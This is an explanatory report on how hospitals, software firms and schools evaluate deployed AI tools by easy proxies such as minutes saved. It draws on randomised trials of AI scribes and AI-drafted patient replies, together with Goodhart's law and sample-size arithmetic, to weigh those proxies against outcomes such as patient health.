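# When deployed AI is judged by the benefit that is easiest to show

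## What does it mean to judge an AI tool by a proxy?

Hospitals, software companies and schools buy AI tools because they want healthier patients, working software and pupils who know more. Those results are slow and expensive to measure, so buyers, vendors and researchers mostly report a proxy, a quicker measure such as minutes saved, code produced, exercises solved or user satisfaction. An improvement in the proxy may or may not mean an improvement in the result, and people often assume the connection between them without checking it.

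Cleveland Clinic, a large non-profit hospital system in Ohio, is a typical case. In spring 2025 it began offering its outpatient clinicians an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and approve. In the hospital's 2025 article *Less Typing, More Talking*, its chief digital officer, Rohit Chandra, describes the promise of AI in healthcare as "a higher level of safety and quality" and a better experience for patients and staff. He credits the scribe with delivering on that promise. The early results in the article measure time saved and how often clinicians used the scribe. Clinicians spent two minutes less per appointment writing and reviewing notes, and 14 minutes less per day. Active users relied on the scribe for 76% of their scheduled office visits. The article has no figures for missed diagnoses, medication errors or any other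 patient outcome.

A fuller account from August 2026, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026), lists utilization, documentation time, clinician satisfaction and financial indicators as the "value metrics" that the hospital and its vendor, Ambience Healthcare, agreed to monitor. Some of the paper's authors work for the vendor. A patient would probably ask whether the doctor now misses less, which none of these metrics measures. The hospital had bought the scribe to deal with burnout, paperwork and clinicians leaving. Documentation time and satisfaction are sensible measures for those problems, but the list includes no measure of Chandra's larger promise.

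### The terms

The target outcome is the result that an organisation deploys a tool to improve. A proxy is a measure that people use in its place because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to obtain. The same measure can be either, depending on the aim. The minutes doctors spend writing notes are the target outcome if the aim is to relieve them of paperwork, and a proxy if the aim is better health. Medical researchers call a proxy a surrogate endpoint when they use it in a trial to predict an effect on health. HTA Glossary's *surrogate endpoint* gives the example of blood pressure, which matters little to a patient in itself but is a risk factor for stroke and heart attacks.

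Self-report is what users say a tool did for them, as opposed to what logs, tests or audits record. When Cooper University Health Care in New Jersey adopted Microsoft's scribe, the headline figure was 4.15 minutes saved per patient. *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that this figure came from a Microsoft survey of 30 users, so despite its precision it rests on the impressions of people the seller asked. Self-report is different from a proxy, though. A computer log of documentation time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion but is still only a proxy for health, while only the doctor can report their own exhaustion.

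A randomised trial assigns people or tasks by chance to use the tool or go without it. According to YHEC's *Randomised controlled trial* (2016), an entry by a health economics consultancy, the main value of this is that it makes the groups as alike as possible in both measured and unmeasured traits. This matters for a pilot like Cleveland Clinic's, which recruited about 250 physicians, including some who liked technology and some who struggled to finish their charts. Enthusiasts may do well with any new tool, and physicians who were unusually slow one quarter will often be quicker the next, even without a scribe. In a simple before-and-after comparison, both effects would look like benefits of the software.

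Random assignment can show whether the tool caused a change, but not whether the change was worth measuring. That depends on the primary outcome, the result researchers choose in advance as a trial's main test. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on reporting randomised trials, defines it as the prespecified outcome of greatest importance to the relevant stakeholders, and lists patients first among them. Researchers also use the primary outcome to calculate how many participants they need, so a trial large enough to detect a two-minute saving can be far too small to detect anything rarer, such as harm from a wrong note.

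### From the tool to the target

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies program logic models to automated decision systems. These models come from program evaluation, the field that studies whether social programmes work. A program logic model is a diagram of what has to happen between a tool and its target. It runs from an organisation's resources through its activities to short-term outcomes and then to its ultimate goals, and is short for the tools discussed here.

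| Tool | What changes first | What has to follow | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Less time writing notes | More attention to the patient, or more rest; then better decisions | Health |
| Coding assistant | Code written faster | Changes that reach users | Reliable software |
| Lesson planner | Less time preparing | Better teaching | Pupils' knowledge |
| AI tutor | More exercises solved | Practice that teaches the pupil something | Pupils' knowledge |

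The usual proxies come from the second column. Everything to the right of it is a prediction, and each step can fail.

*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which note-writing took modestly less time with an AI scribe but the notes grew, so the next clinician may spend some of the saved time reading. In a small study in Singapore, saved time did come with more attention to patients. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. With the scribe, documentation time fell by 15%, the share of the visit that clinicians spent in eye contact rose from about 70% to 77%, and 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The study was not randomised and the clinicians were experienced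 users, but it measured attention as well as time.

At other sites, the time saved by AI scribes did not necessarily give clinicians free evenings. Some of Cooper's clinicians added patients to their schedules. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a multi-site study in which work in the electronic health record outside office hours did not differ significantly between clinicians with and without a scribe.

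In *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, Hassey and Gooch (2026) question whether more attention leads to better decisions. They do not dispute NHS England's figures for scribes, which include two to three minutes saved per consultation. They worry that doctors do some of their clinical thinking while composing the note, so a scribe that removes the writing may remove part of the thinking too. They argue this from practice, without measurements, and a trial that counted only minutes could not test it.

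A tool can also affect the target without going through the measured step. A scribe that leaves out an allergy affects care whether or not it saves anyone time. So does one that misses what a patient conveyed by body language, a risk that Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (2026) reports from a review. How often such errors injure patients is still an open question, and *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists their effect on safety and health among the things that need more research. So even if every step in the chain holds, the harm done by the other route can outweigh the benefit.

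With coding assistants, the problem usually comes after the code is written. Someone has to review, test and release each change, and writing code faster doesn't shorten the queue for review. Code can also ship quickly and break later. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, endorses a commentator's view that teams with the highest AI budgets often get only a marginal increase in delivered software for ten times the cost. This is better taken as an informed opinion than as a finding.

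In schools, the hour that a lesson-planning tool saves a teacher may go into better lessons, marking or an evening off. A pupil who solves twenty exercises with an AI tutor may have learned the method, or only how to ask the tutor. Liu and colleagues cite two older systems with different results. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are at risk of leaving school, but an observational study suggested that it had weak or no effects on how those pupils did. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A warning helps a pupil only if somebody acts on it and the action works. The Georgia State trial also shows that it is possible to measure the outcome education aims for, though in this case it took six years.

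### Three faults that people confuse

Critics of proxies tend to run together three complaints that have different causes and different cures.

Judging an AI tool by a proxy can mean choosing a measure because benefit shows on it easily. In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 papers on the evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They found technical measures, such as accuracy and speed, in 83% of the papers and human-centred ones, such as trust or fit with people's work, in 30%. Only 5% tracked anything over time. They attribute the pattern to a preference for metrics that researchers can automate, replicate and put on a leaderboard. The exact shares deserve some caution, because the review also reports technical measures in 96%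 of academic papers and 87% of industry ones, and both groups cannot be above their combined average. An error of that size would not remove the imbalance.

An AI tool can be judged by a proxy without anyone being dishonest, but researchers can also pick the measure after seeing the results. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on writing trial protocols, major discrepancies between the primary outcome in a trial's protocol and the one in the final publication are common, and they favour statistically significant results. In samples of protocols from Switzerland and Denmark, 18% and 25% named no primary outcome. These figures describe medical trials in general. An in-house evaluation of a new AI tool usually has no public protocol, so an outsider could not detect a change of measure.

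Gaming is a different problem, because it starts only after the measure has been chosen and somebody's standing depends on it. Goodhart's law describes this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, but most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks adopted monetary metrics as targets because the metrics tracked inflation, and that the relationship then broke down in most countries.

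Software companies provided an example in 2026, when token counts became a proxy for useful work with AI. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI vendors meter and bill the use of a language model. An employee at Meta built an internal leaderboard that ranked some 85,000 colleagues by token consumption, and in 30 days the total passed 60 trillion. The Decoder reports that some employees left AI agents running for hours to pad their numbers. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching it. A high token count had been at least weak evidence that someone had found a use for the tools, but after the leaderboard it might only mean that someone had left an agent running to raise their rank.

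The damage such pressure does depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses this gap mathematically, especially its "tails", meaning how often it takes extreme values. If extreme gaps are common (a heavy tail), the paper can construct a case of over-optimisation, in which people or programs push the metric past the point where a higher score still serves the goal. Intuitively, the highest scores then belong mostly to cases where the metric is a poor measure of the goal. Token counts seem to have this kind of heavy tail. Meta's total is about 700 million tokens per employee, while the heaviest user averaged 281 billion, hundreds of times as much, and is unlikely to have done hundreds of times the work.

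A measure can also capture its concept badly when nobody picked it to flatter a product and nobody is gaming it. Liu and colleagues call this proxy-construct mismatch, where the "construct" is what the evaluator means to measure. Their main example is an algorithm that many American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its evaluators used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs, and by that measure it looked equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients faced barriers to getting care, so they typically had lower costs than white patients who were just as ill. When researchers checked the algorithm against more direct measures of need, they found large racial disparities. More cost data would not have helped, because the data were correct but measured spending rather than need.

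Most studies introduce a small mismatch when they measure documentation time, because they use time stamps from the electronic health record. Tan and Heng used observers instead because time stamps may not reflect the time clinicians actually spend documenting. Liu and colleagues also distinguish constructs that nobody can observe, such as true rates of crime, from those that could be measured but have not been, such as each patient's needs as judged by a detailed assessment. Most target outcomes for AI tools can be measured. Auditors can check notes for errors, engineers can count failures, and teachers can test students without access to the AI.

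### When a proxy is good enough

Using a proxy can still be reasonable. Strokes take years to happen, so doctors should act on high blood pressure before one occurs. They can rely on blood pressure because a long record of evidence, which has to meet demanding conditions, shows what follows from it. A hospital in the second month of a pilot has no such record for minutes saved, but it still has to decide whether to continue. It can reasonably consider those minutes, provided that it treats them as an early sign.

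Saved time can also be the goal itself. According to MedCity News' *Ambient Scribes Improve Clinician Retention, Cleveland Clinic Research Shows* (2026), Cleveland Clinic did not require its clinicians to see more patients in exchange for the scribe. A doctor who finishes her notes before dinner benefits even if her patients' health doesn't improve. Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026) uses the British term for scribes, ambient voice technology, and calls time saved "a starting point". It lists staff wellbeing among the things that can give that time value, along with fuller consultations, better records and extra capacity, and advises services to agree which of these they want before the tool goes live.

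A hospital that aims to improve its staff's working lives still has to measure the improvement, and here too the number that is easiest to collect comes first. In Merlino and colleagues' paper, 60% of users agreed that the scribe had made them more likely to remain in practice. Those users were reporting their own intentions. The target is whether they stay, which any hospital can find out in a year or two by counting who left.

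## Why does time saved so often become the measure?

Hospitals measure time largely because they already have the data. An electronic health record logs what each user opens, clicks and sends, and when, so a researcher can work out how long a task took without questioning or watching anybody. In 2023 UC San Diego Health used its log to test software that drafts replies to patients' messages. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, timed 10,679 replies. They counted reading time from when a physician selected a message to the click that began a reply, and replying time from that click to sending. Opinions are harder to collect. At Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied similar software and offered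 clinicians a $20 gift card for completing two surveys, and 73 of 162 completed both.

Log times are less exact than they look, because a long gap between two clicks may be careful thought or a phone call, and the researcher has to decide which. Garcia and colleagues discarded times above 50 minutes. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a Dutch university hospital, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) discarded reading times above ten minutes and drafting times above six.

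Still, no log records whether a reply was any good, and Garcia and colleagues point out that neither clinicians nor patients have a reference standard for one. Researchers often fall back on edit distance, a count of how much the clinician changed the draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which describes an error-checking system, calls this measure superficial. In *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging, Wang and Wang (2026) explain that a clinician may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because they hardly read it.

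Researchers who study AI agents also prefer what is easy to record, though for them that isn't time. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues selected their 84 papers from 138 and checked which kinds of measure each one included. They found at least one safety measure in 53% of the papers and at least one economic measure in 30%. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred measures. Time savings count as economic in this scheme, so at most 30% of the papers measured them. An agent's developer can run a benchmark overnight without users, so there is no one whose time the agent might save, while a hospital reports minutes because it has a log and no benchmark.

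If anything, these counts overstate the attention given to the neglected categories, because a paper needed only one measure in a category to be counted, and it qualified as human-centred even if a language model had stood in for the users. Only 18% of the human-centred measures and 12% of the economic ones used a validated instrument, while 72% of the technical ones referred to a formal benchmark. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues conclude that the industry's productivity claims are premature. That seems right, though a missing measurement leaves a claim unproven rather than refuted.

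Time savings also appear quickly. The San Diego team compared three-week periods and the Stanford team five-week periods, whereas the Georgia State advising trial took six years to show its effect on graduation. Few evaluators check what happens later. Wang and Wang found evidence of continued use in only one of their 17 studies, and that evidence was limited.

### Who gains from counting minutes

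Saved time can easily be converted into money. Most American healthcare runs on fee-for-service, in which insurers pay for each visit, test or procedure, so a hospital could use a free half-hour to bill for another visit. Healthcare Dive's *Could artificial intelligence increase clinician burden?* quotes Microsoft's marketing for its scribe, which promises five minutes saved per encounter and "13 additional appointment slots per provider, per month". Hospital accounts have no similar entry for a missed diagnosis that a scribe prevents.

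Time saved doesn't turn into extra appointments as directly as the marketing suggests. A doctor who saves five minutes on each of 15 visits a day would save 25 hours over 20 working days, while thirteen half-hour appointments take up six and a half hours. Wang and Wang insist on treating time saved, extra capacity and cash as three separate things. Only one of their 17 studies measured what the software cost to put in place, so a hospital can easily have an estimate of the revenue before it has an estimate of the cost.

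The people who report time savings often benefit from the figures. According to Healthcare Dive, the scribe companies Abridge and Nabla each claim to save clinicians about two hours a day. Cleveland Clinic, using a different company's product, measured 14 minutes. Vendors also hold much of the data. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the scribe company Tandem Health, had editing records for all those notes, from 1,295 clinicians. It based its figure for the change in documentation time on survey answers from 177 clinicians.

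An organisation with an interest in the result can still report it accurately. San Diego and Stanford were early adopters working with Epic, the company that supplies their health records, and had reason to hope for a time saving, but both published results showing none. The incentive probably influences which outcome an organisation measures more than it influences the number it reports.

What people measure also depends on what they think the tool is for. A developer who defines success as the number of patients seen will build a dashboard that shows that number. *AI saves time—but for whom?* (Sauerbrei, 2026) reports interviews with 11 clinicians who used AI and 10 people who developed it. The developers put efficiency first, meaning results for the whole system such as the number of patients seen and fewer errors. The clinicians also stressed the relationship between doctor and patient.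 The sample is too small to show how common either view is, and fewer errors would matter to patients too.

Policymakers have tended to assume that the two aims coincide, because doctors will spend the time they save on their patients. Anyone who assumes this can count saved time as a benefit to patients without checking how doctors used it. In the doctoral thesis behind the interviews, *The Efficient Doctor-Patient Relationship* (2024), Sauerbrei found no convincing evidence that AI improves the relationship by saving doctors time.

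### What it takes to detect a change in health

Drafting software directly affects the task being timed. If replies speed up after a hospital switches it on, but not for colleagues without it, the software is the likely cause. A patient's health also depends on the illness, the treatment, other staff and what happens at home, so the software's effect on it is harder to isolate. Wang and Wang describe a randomised trial in which AI software reviewed the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospital staff received feedback on the care they gave. Compliance with a standard set of treatment steps was 82.9% with the software and 70.1% without it. The researchers detected no change in admissions to intensive care or in deaths within 30 days. The extra compliance may have done little for survival, or its benefit may have been too small for the trial to detect.

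How small is too small can be worked out in advance. Suppose a scribe lowers the rate of some adverse event, such as a harmful medication error, from 2.0% to 1.8%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of seeing one, in either direction, where none exists (the two-sided 5% level). The number of patients they need in each arm of the trial is

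n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Putting in the rates gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.002², or about 73,000 patients per arm. Even with that many patients, the researchers would have to detect a difference between roughly 1,460 events and 1,314. The required sample is so large mainly because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference. If the scribe halved the rate to 1.0%, about 2,300 patients per arm would be enough.

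This calculation treats patients as independent. In practice, researchers assign the scribe to clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar their results are. With 300 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 4. The trial would then need about 290,000 patients and nearly 1,000 clinicians in each arm.

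Time is much easier to study. For an average such as minutes per note, the number of clinicians per arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much clinicians differ from one another, and d is the saving the trial should be able to detect. A saving of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 clinicians per arm, or 350 in all. Tai-Seale and colleagues needed only 46 physicians, because they were looking for a large effect, a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages. The scribe trial in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* had 238 physicians and 72,000 patient encounters. That is a respectable size for a study of time, but about half of what a two-arm trial of the adverse event would need before any correction for clustering.

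So a single hospital has a good statistical reason not to make a rare harm its primary outcome, but that reason doesn't apply to common errors. If 20% of notes contained a mistake and a scribe reduced that to 18%, a trial would need about 6,000 notes per arm to detect the difference, again before adjusting for clustering. But somebody would have to read all 12,000 notes to find the mistakes, while the log records the time spent on them automatically.

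### When the time saving does not appear

The time saved can also fall short of expectations, and studies of AI-drafted replies to patients show what people do when that happens. Messages from patients rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and answering them became a leading cause of clinician burnout. Epic's software used the language model GPT-4 to draft a reply to each eligible message, and the clinician could start from that draft or from a blank reply.

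A San Diego study randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians, 25 to get the drafts at once and 27 to wait three weeks, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who had not volunteered. With drafts available, reading time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), perhaps because physicians now had two texts to read. The rise was small in absolute terms, with the median going from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that got drafts at once. Replying time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance, and replies became 17.9% longer.

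The journal article reports this plainly. UC San Diego's announcement has a different emphasis, starting with its title, *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*. The senior author, Christopher Longhurst, says that physicians clearly appreciated the help, "which lowered cognitive burden", and that longer messages suggest higher quality. His co-author Marlene Millen says that the team was surprised to find no time saved, but that the drafts may help prevent burnout.

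The study had no scale for cognitive burden or burnout. Both statements relied on comments from a survey about whether physicians would recommend the drafts, and the comments were mixed. One physician liked the empathetic tone, and another said the drafts had created more work. Length is also weak evidence of quality. For a patient with a sore elbow, the software drafted a 103-word reply that raised the possibility of an x-ray. The physician sent a 59-word reply that said an x-ray was unlikely to show much and recommended an examination first.

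Stanford's evidence on burden is better, because Garcia and colleagues gave clinicians established questionnaires before and after the pilot. Task load fell from 61.31 to 47.26 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reading and writing times did not change significantly. But the study had no control group, and Garcia and colleagues warn that the scores may have improved because the tool was new or because clinicians knew they were being observed.

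The usage figures are another reason for doubt. Clinicians used a draft for 20% of the replies where one was available, an average of 8.6 drafts each over five weeks. Physicians and advanced practitioners in gastroenterology averaged 1.1. Yet among the 21 of them who answered both surveys, reported task load fell from about 65 to 48, and more were critical of the tool than enthusiastic about it. Those who answered may have used more drafts than their colleagues, but it is still hard to believe that the drafts account for the whole improvement.

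Later studies have found at most a small time saving. Proctor, Lawton and Sinha (2025), in *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout*, followed 323 clinicians and support staff for a year. Wang and Wang give the average saving as 13 seconds per message, with 23 seconds for support staff and 3 for clinicians. In NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, which covers more than 55,000 messages, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, and may have done so for easier messages. Reviewing drafts, including those they ignored, often used up the time saved.

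In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from a blank reply (a median of 74 seconds against 88), but more time reading before they began (53 against 34). In total they took 153 seconds against 157, a difference well within chance. Because clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that clinicians may see other benefits, such as less mental effort or a better tone, but they acknowledge that they measured none of these. The 58% also overstates how much clinicians used the drafts, since in more than half of those replies they kept almost nothing of the draft.

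Researchers may have changed their measure of success for an innocent reason: they expected the software to save time, tried it, and learned that it does something else. This explanation is largely convincing for Stanford. Garcia and colleagues had chosen draft use as their primary outcome, with time and well-being as secondary ones, and they handed out the first questionnaire before anyone could know what the logs would show. Editing may well be less tiring than writing, even when it takes as long. Clinicians also seem to distinguish the two benefits. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a deployment in which 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought the drafts could reduce their mental load and 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout*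 uses the Stanford figures to argue for measuring mental load alongside time, which is sensible advice.

This explanation fits the San Diego announcement less well, because the new benefit had not been measured. Researchers who look for relief also don't always find it. In a 2026 survey of healthcare professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, users of generative AI estimated that it saved them about 26 minutes of documentation a day. After adjusting for measured differences between users and non-users, the researchers found no significant difference in the documentation burden or emotional exhaustion that the two groups reported. The survey covered general-purpose tools rather than Epic's drafts, so it doesn't contradict Stanford's result, but it is a reason not to assume that AI has reduced burden whenever no time savings are found.

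If the expected benefit doesn't appear but researchers notice another, the second is a reasonable hypothesis for the next study, which should name it in advance and include a comparison group. Some of the San Diego team have since turned to the claim about quality. *Replies Written With vs Without Generative AI Assistance* (Fiorella, MacMillen and colleagues, 2026) examines perceived empathy and quality in real correspondence with patients. Dartmouth researchers analysed more than 146,000 portal conversations and found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that they next plan to study how long doctors spend editing the drafts, whether a model of their own lightens the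 workload, and how doctors and patients rate it.

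## How much time do AI scribes save, and does that explain lower burnout?

Unlike software that drafts replies to patients, AI scribes usually save time, though far less than their makers advertise. In the better-controlled studies, the saving is often about a tenth of documentation time or less. Clinicians with a scribe also report less burnout, but the time saved looks too small to explain the improvement. This is partly because some of the largest falls in burnout come from the weakest studies, but the randomised trials show a mismatch too.

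### What the scribe replaces and what the log counts

Once the patient has agreed, the clinician starts recording, often on a phone. The software transcribes the conversation, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft note. The scribe does the composing and typing, but the clinician still has to read old records, deal with test results and answer messages, and must now check the draft as well.

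How much time an AI scribe saves depends on how the clinician wrote notes before. In the staged primary care visits in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a cut of 69.1%. Savings in real clinics are much smaller, partly because few clinicians there write notes from scratch. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 85% of clinicians already used templates and 59% used a speech-recognition product. An AI scribe can also save less time than a human one. In one emergency department described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, doctors spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe.

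Many American studies take their times from Signal, Epic's database summarising how people use its health record. Some researchers report minutes per note. Others report minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients, so that they can compare a full-time clinician with one who sees patients two mornings a week. A few clinicians with very little scheduled time can distort the average on this second measure. For example, a doctor with one scheduled hour and two hours of evening charting is counted as charting for 16 hours per eight scheduled hours.

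Researchers define after-hours work in different ways. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a 2026 report by Harvey, Morita and colleagues on a pilot in Hawaii, uses Epic's "pajama time", which covers charting before 7 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m. on weekdays, plus time outside scheduled hours on weekends and holidays. Other researchers count all use of the record outside scheduled hours. If a doctor has no patients on Tuesday afternoon and spends it writing notes, that time counts as after-hours work under the second definition but not as pajama time.

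### The randomised trials

The UCLA trial, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of writing notes, for two months from November 2024. The randomization balanced the three groups on earlier note time, burnout and clinic days per week. The primary outcome was the change in time spent writing each note.

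According to UCLA Health, time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds for physicians with Nabla, a drop of 41 seconds. It also fell in the control group, which had no scribe, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. A before-and-after study of Nabla alone would therefore have reported a 15% saving. Measured against the control group, Nabla saved 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), or 23 seconds per note. DAX saved 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase in time. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the DAX saving at 5 seconds. The two products' intervals overlap a good deal, so the trial is only weak evidence that Nabla is faster.

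Saving 23 seconds on each of 20 notes adds up to less than eight minutes a day, while Nabla claims to save clinicians about two hours. Low use explains some of the gap, since physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If all of Nabla's time savings came from the visits where physicians used it, they saved about 78 seconds per visit, or 26 minutes a day for a doctor who used it 20 times. This estimate assumes that physicians used Nabla in typical visits, which they may not have done.

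Burnout was a secondary outcome, and both products did about equally well on it. Scores on the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout, stress and the work environment, improved by 2.83 points more with DAX and 2.69 points more with Nabla than in the control group, about 7% of the scale's range in each case. Task load fell by 39.9 points out of 400 with DAX and by 31.7 with Nabla. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla. For Nabla, the confidence intervals for task load and exhaustion just included zero. So the evidence of relief is, if anything, slightly better for DAX, which had no detectable time saving.

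The University of Wisconsin trial mainly studied clinicians' wellbeing. Afshar, Baumann and their colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but the start time is random. They randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves of 22, and each wave started using Abridge's scribe at a different time during the 24-week trial. While the first wave used the scribe, the clinicians still waiting served as its control group, and each clinician's earlier scores provided a second comparison. The analysis also adjusted for the calendar period, because clinicians may be more tired in January than in September with or without a scribe. The design suits a hospital that wants everyone to have the tool soon, but it leaves no control group once the last wave has started.

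The trial had two primary outcomes, both from the Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index. One combined work exhaustion with "interpersonal disengagement", a loss of connection with patients and colleagues. The other was professional fulfilment, or how rewarding clinicians find their work. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, the combined score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), and fulfilment rose by 0.14 (0.004 to 0.28).

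The rise in fulfilment did not count as statistically significant, although its confidence interval excludes zero. The trial had two primary outcomes, which gave it two chances of a false positive, so the researchers split the usual 5% risk and allowed 2.5% for each. The p-value for fulfilment was 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the trial's threshold of 0.025.

With the scribe, clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (0.36 hours). Work outside scheduled hours fell by 30 minutes a day, but this result depended on extreme values, which dividing by scheduled hours can produce. When the researchers dropped the top 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and was no longer statistically significant. The reduction in note time held up under a similar check. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health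 care practitioner well-being* reports that the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day. That figure is closer to the less robust after-hours result than to the 22 minutes saved on notes.

This is still the best evidence that scribes relieve clinicians. Participants completed 99.7% of the surveys, the vendor did not fund the trial, and clinicians used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, about twice the rate at UCLA. But the trial enrolled only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, and they knew when they had it, so UW Health's chief medical information officer, Joel Gordon, goes too far in calling the result "indisputable data".

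*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, at Duke University, which randomised the order in which clinicians tried two scribes. The trial recruited 160 volunteers and analysed surveys from 136 of them. Personal and work-related burnout fell by similar amounts with both products, although one saved about three minutes a day more than the other. There was no group without a scribe, so the fall in burnout is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised one. Pajama time hardly changed, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the choice of participants and the timing of the study may explain this.

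### What happened across five medical centres

The trials are small, and each took place in a single health system. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic centres. The scribes were not assigned at random, so the study used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change among clinicians without scribes from the change among those with them.

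Raw average documentation time per eight scheduled hours fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours among clinicians who received a scribe and rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours among those who did not. These changes differ by 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes, half of which comes from the increase in the comparison group. After adjusting for the month, the number of visits and each clinician's usual level, the estimated reduction was 16.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3), or 10%. Total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%.

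Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* and Howden (2026), in *AI tools for doctors*, both call these "daily reductions". That is right only for a clinician with eight hours of scheduled patients every day, and many academic doctors have far fewer scheduled hours. A doctor with 16 scheduled hours a week would save 32 minutes a week.

Clinicians with a scribe also had about half a visit more per week (0.49) than those without one. This reflects a smaller decline rather than an increase, since in the raw averages, weekly visits fell by 1.47 with a scribe and by 1.83 without one.

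Work outside scheduled hours fell by an estimated 3.1 minutes, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.8 minutes to a rise of 0.5, so a reduction is neither established nor ruled out. The fall became statistically significant when Rotenstein and colleagues left out either of two sites or used a different statistical method. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked 19.7 minutes less outside scheduled hours, while the estimated change for senior physicians was practically zero.

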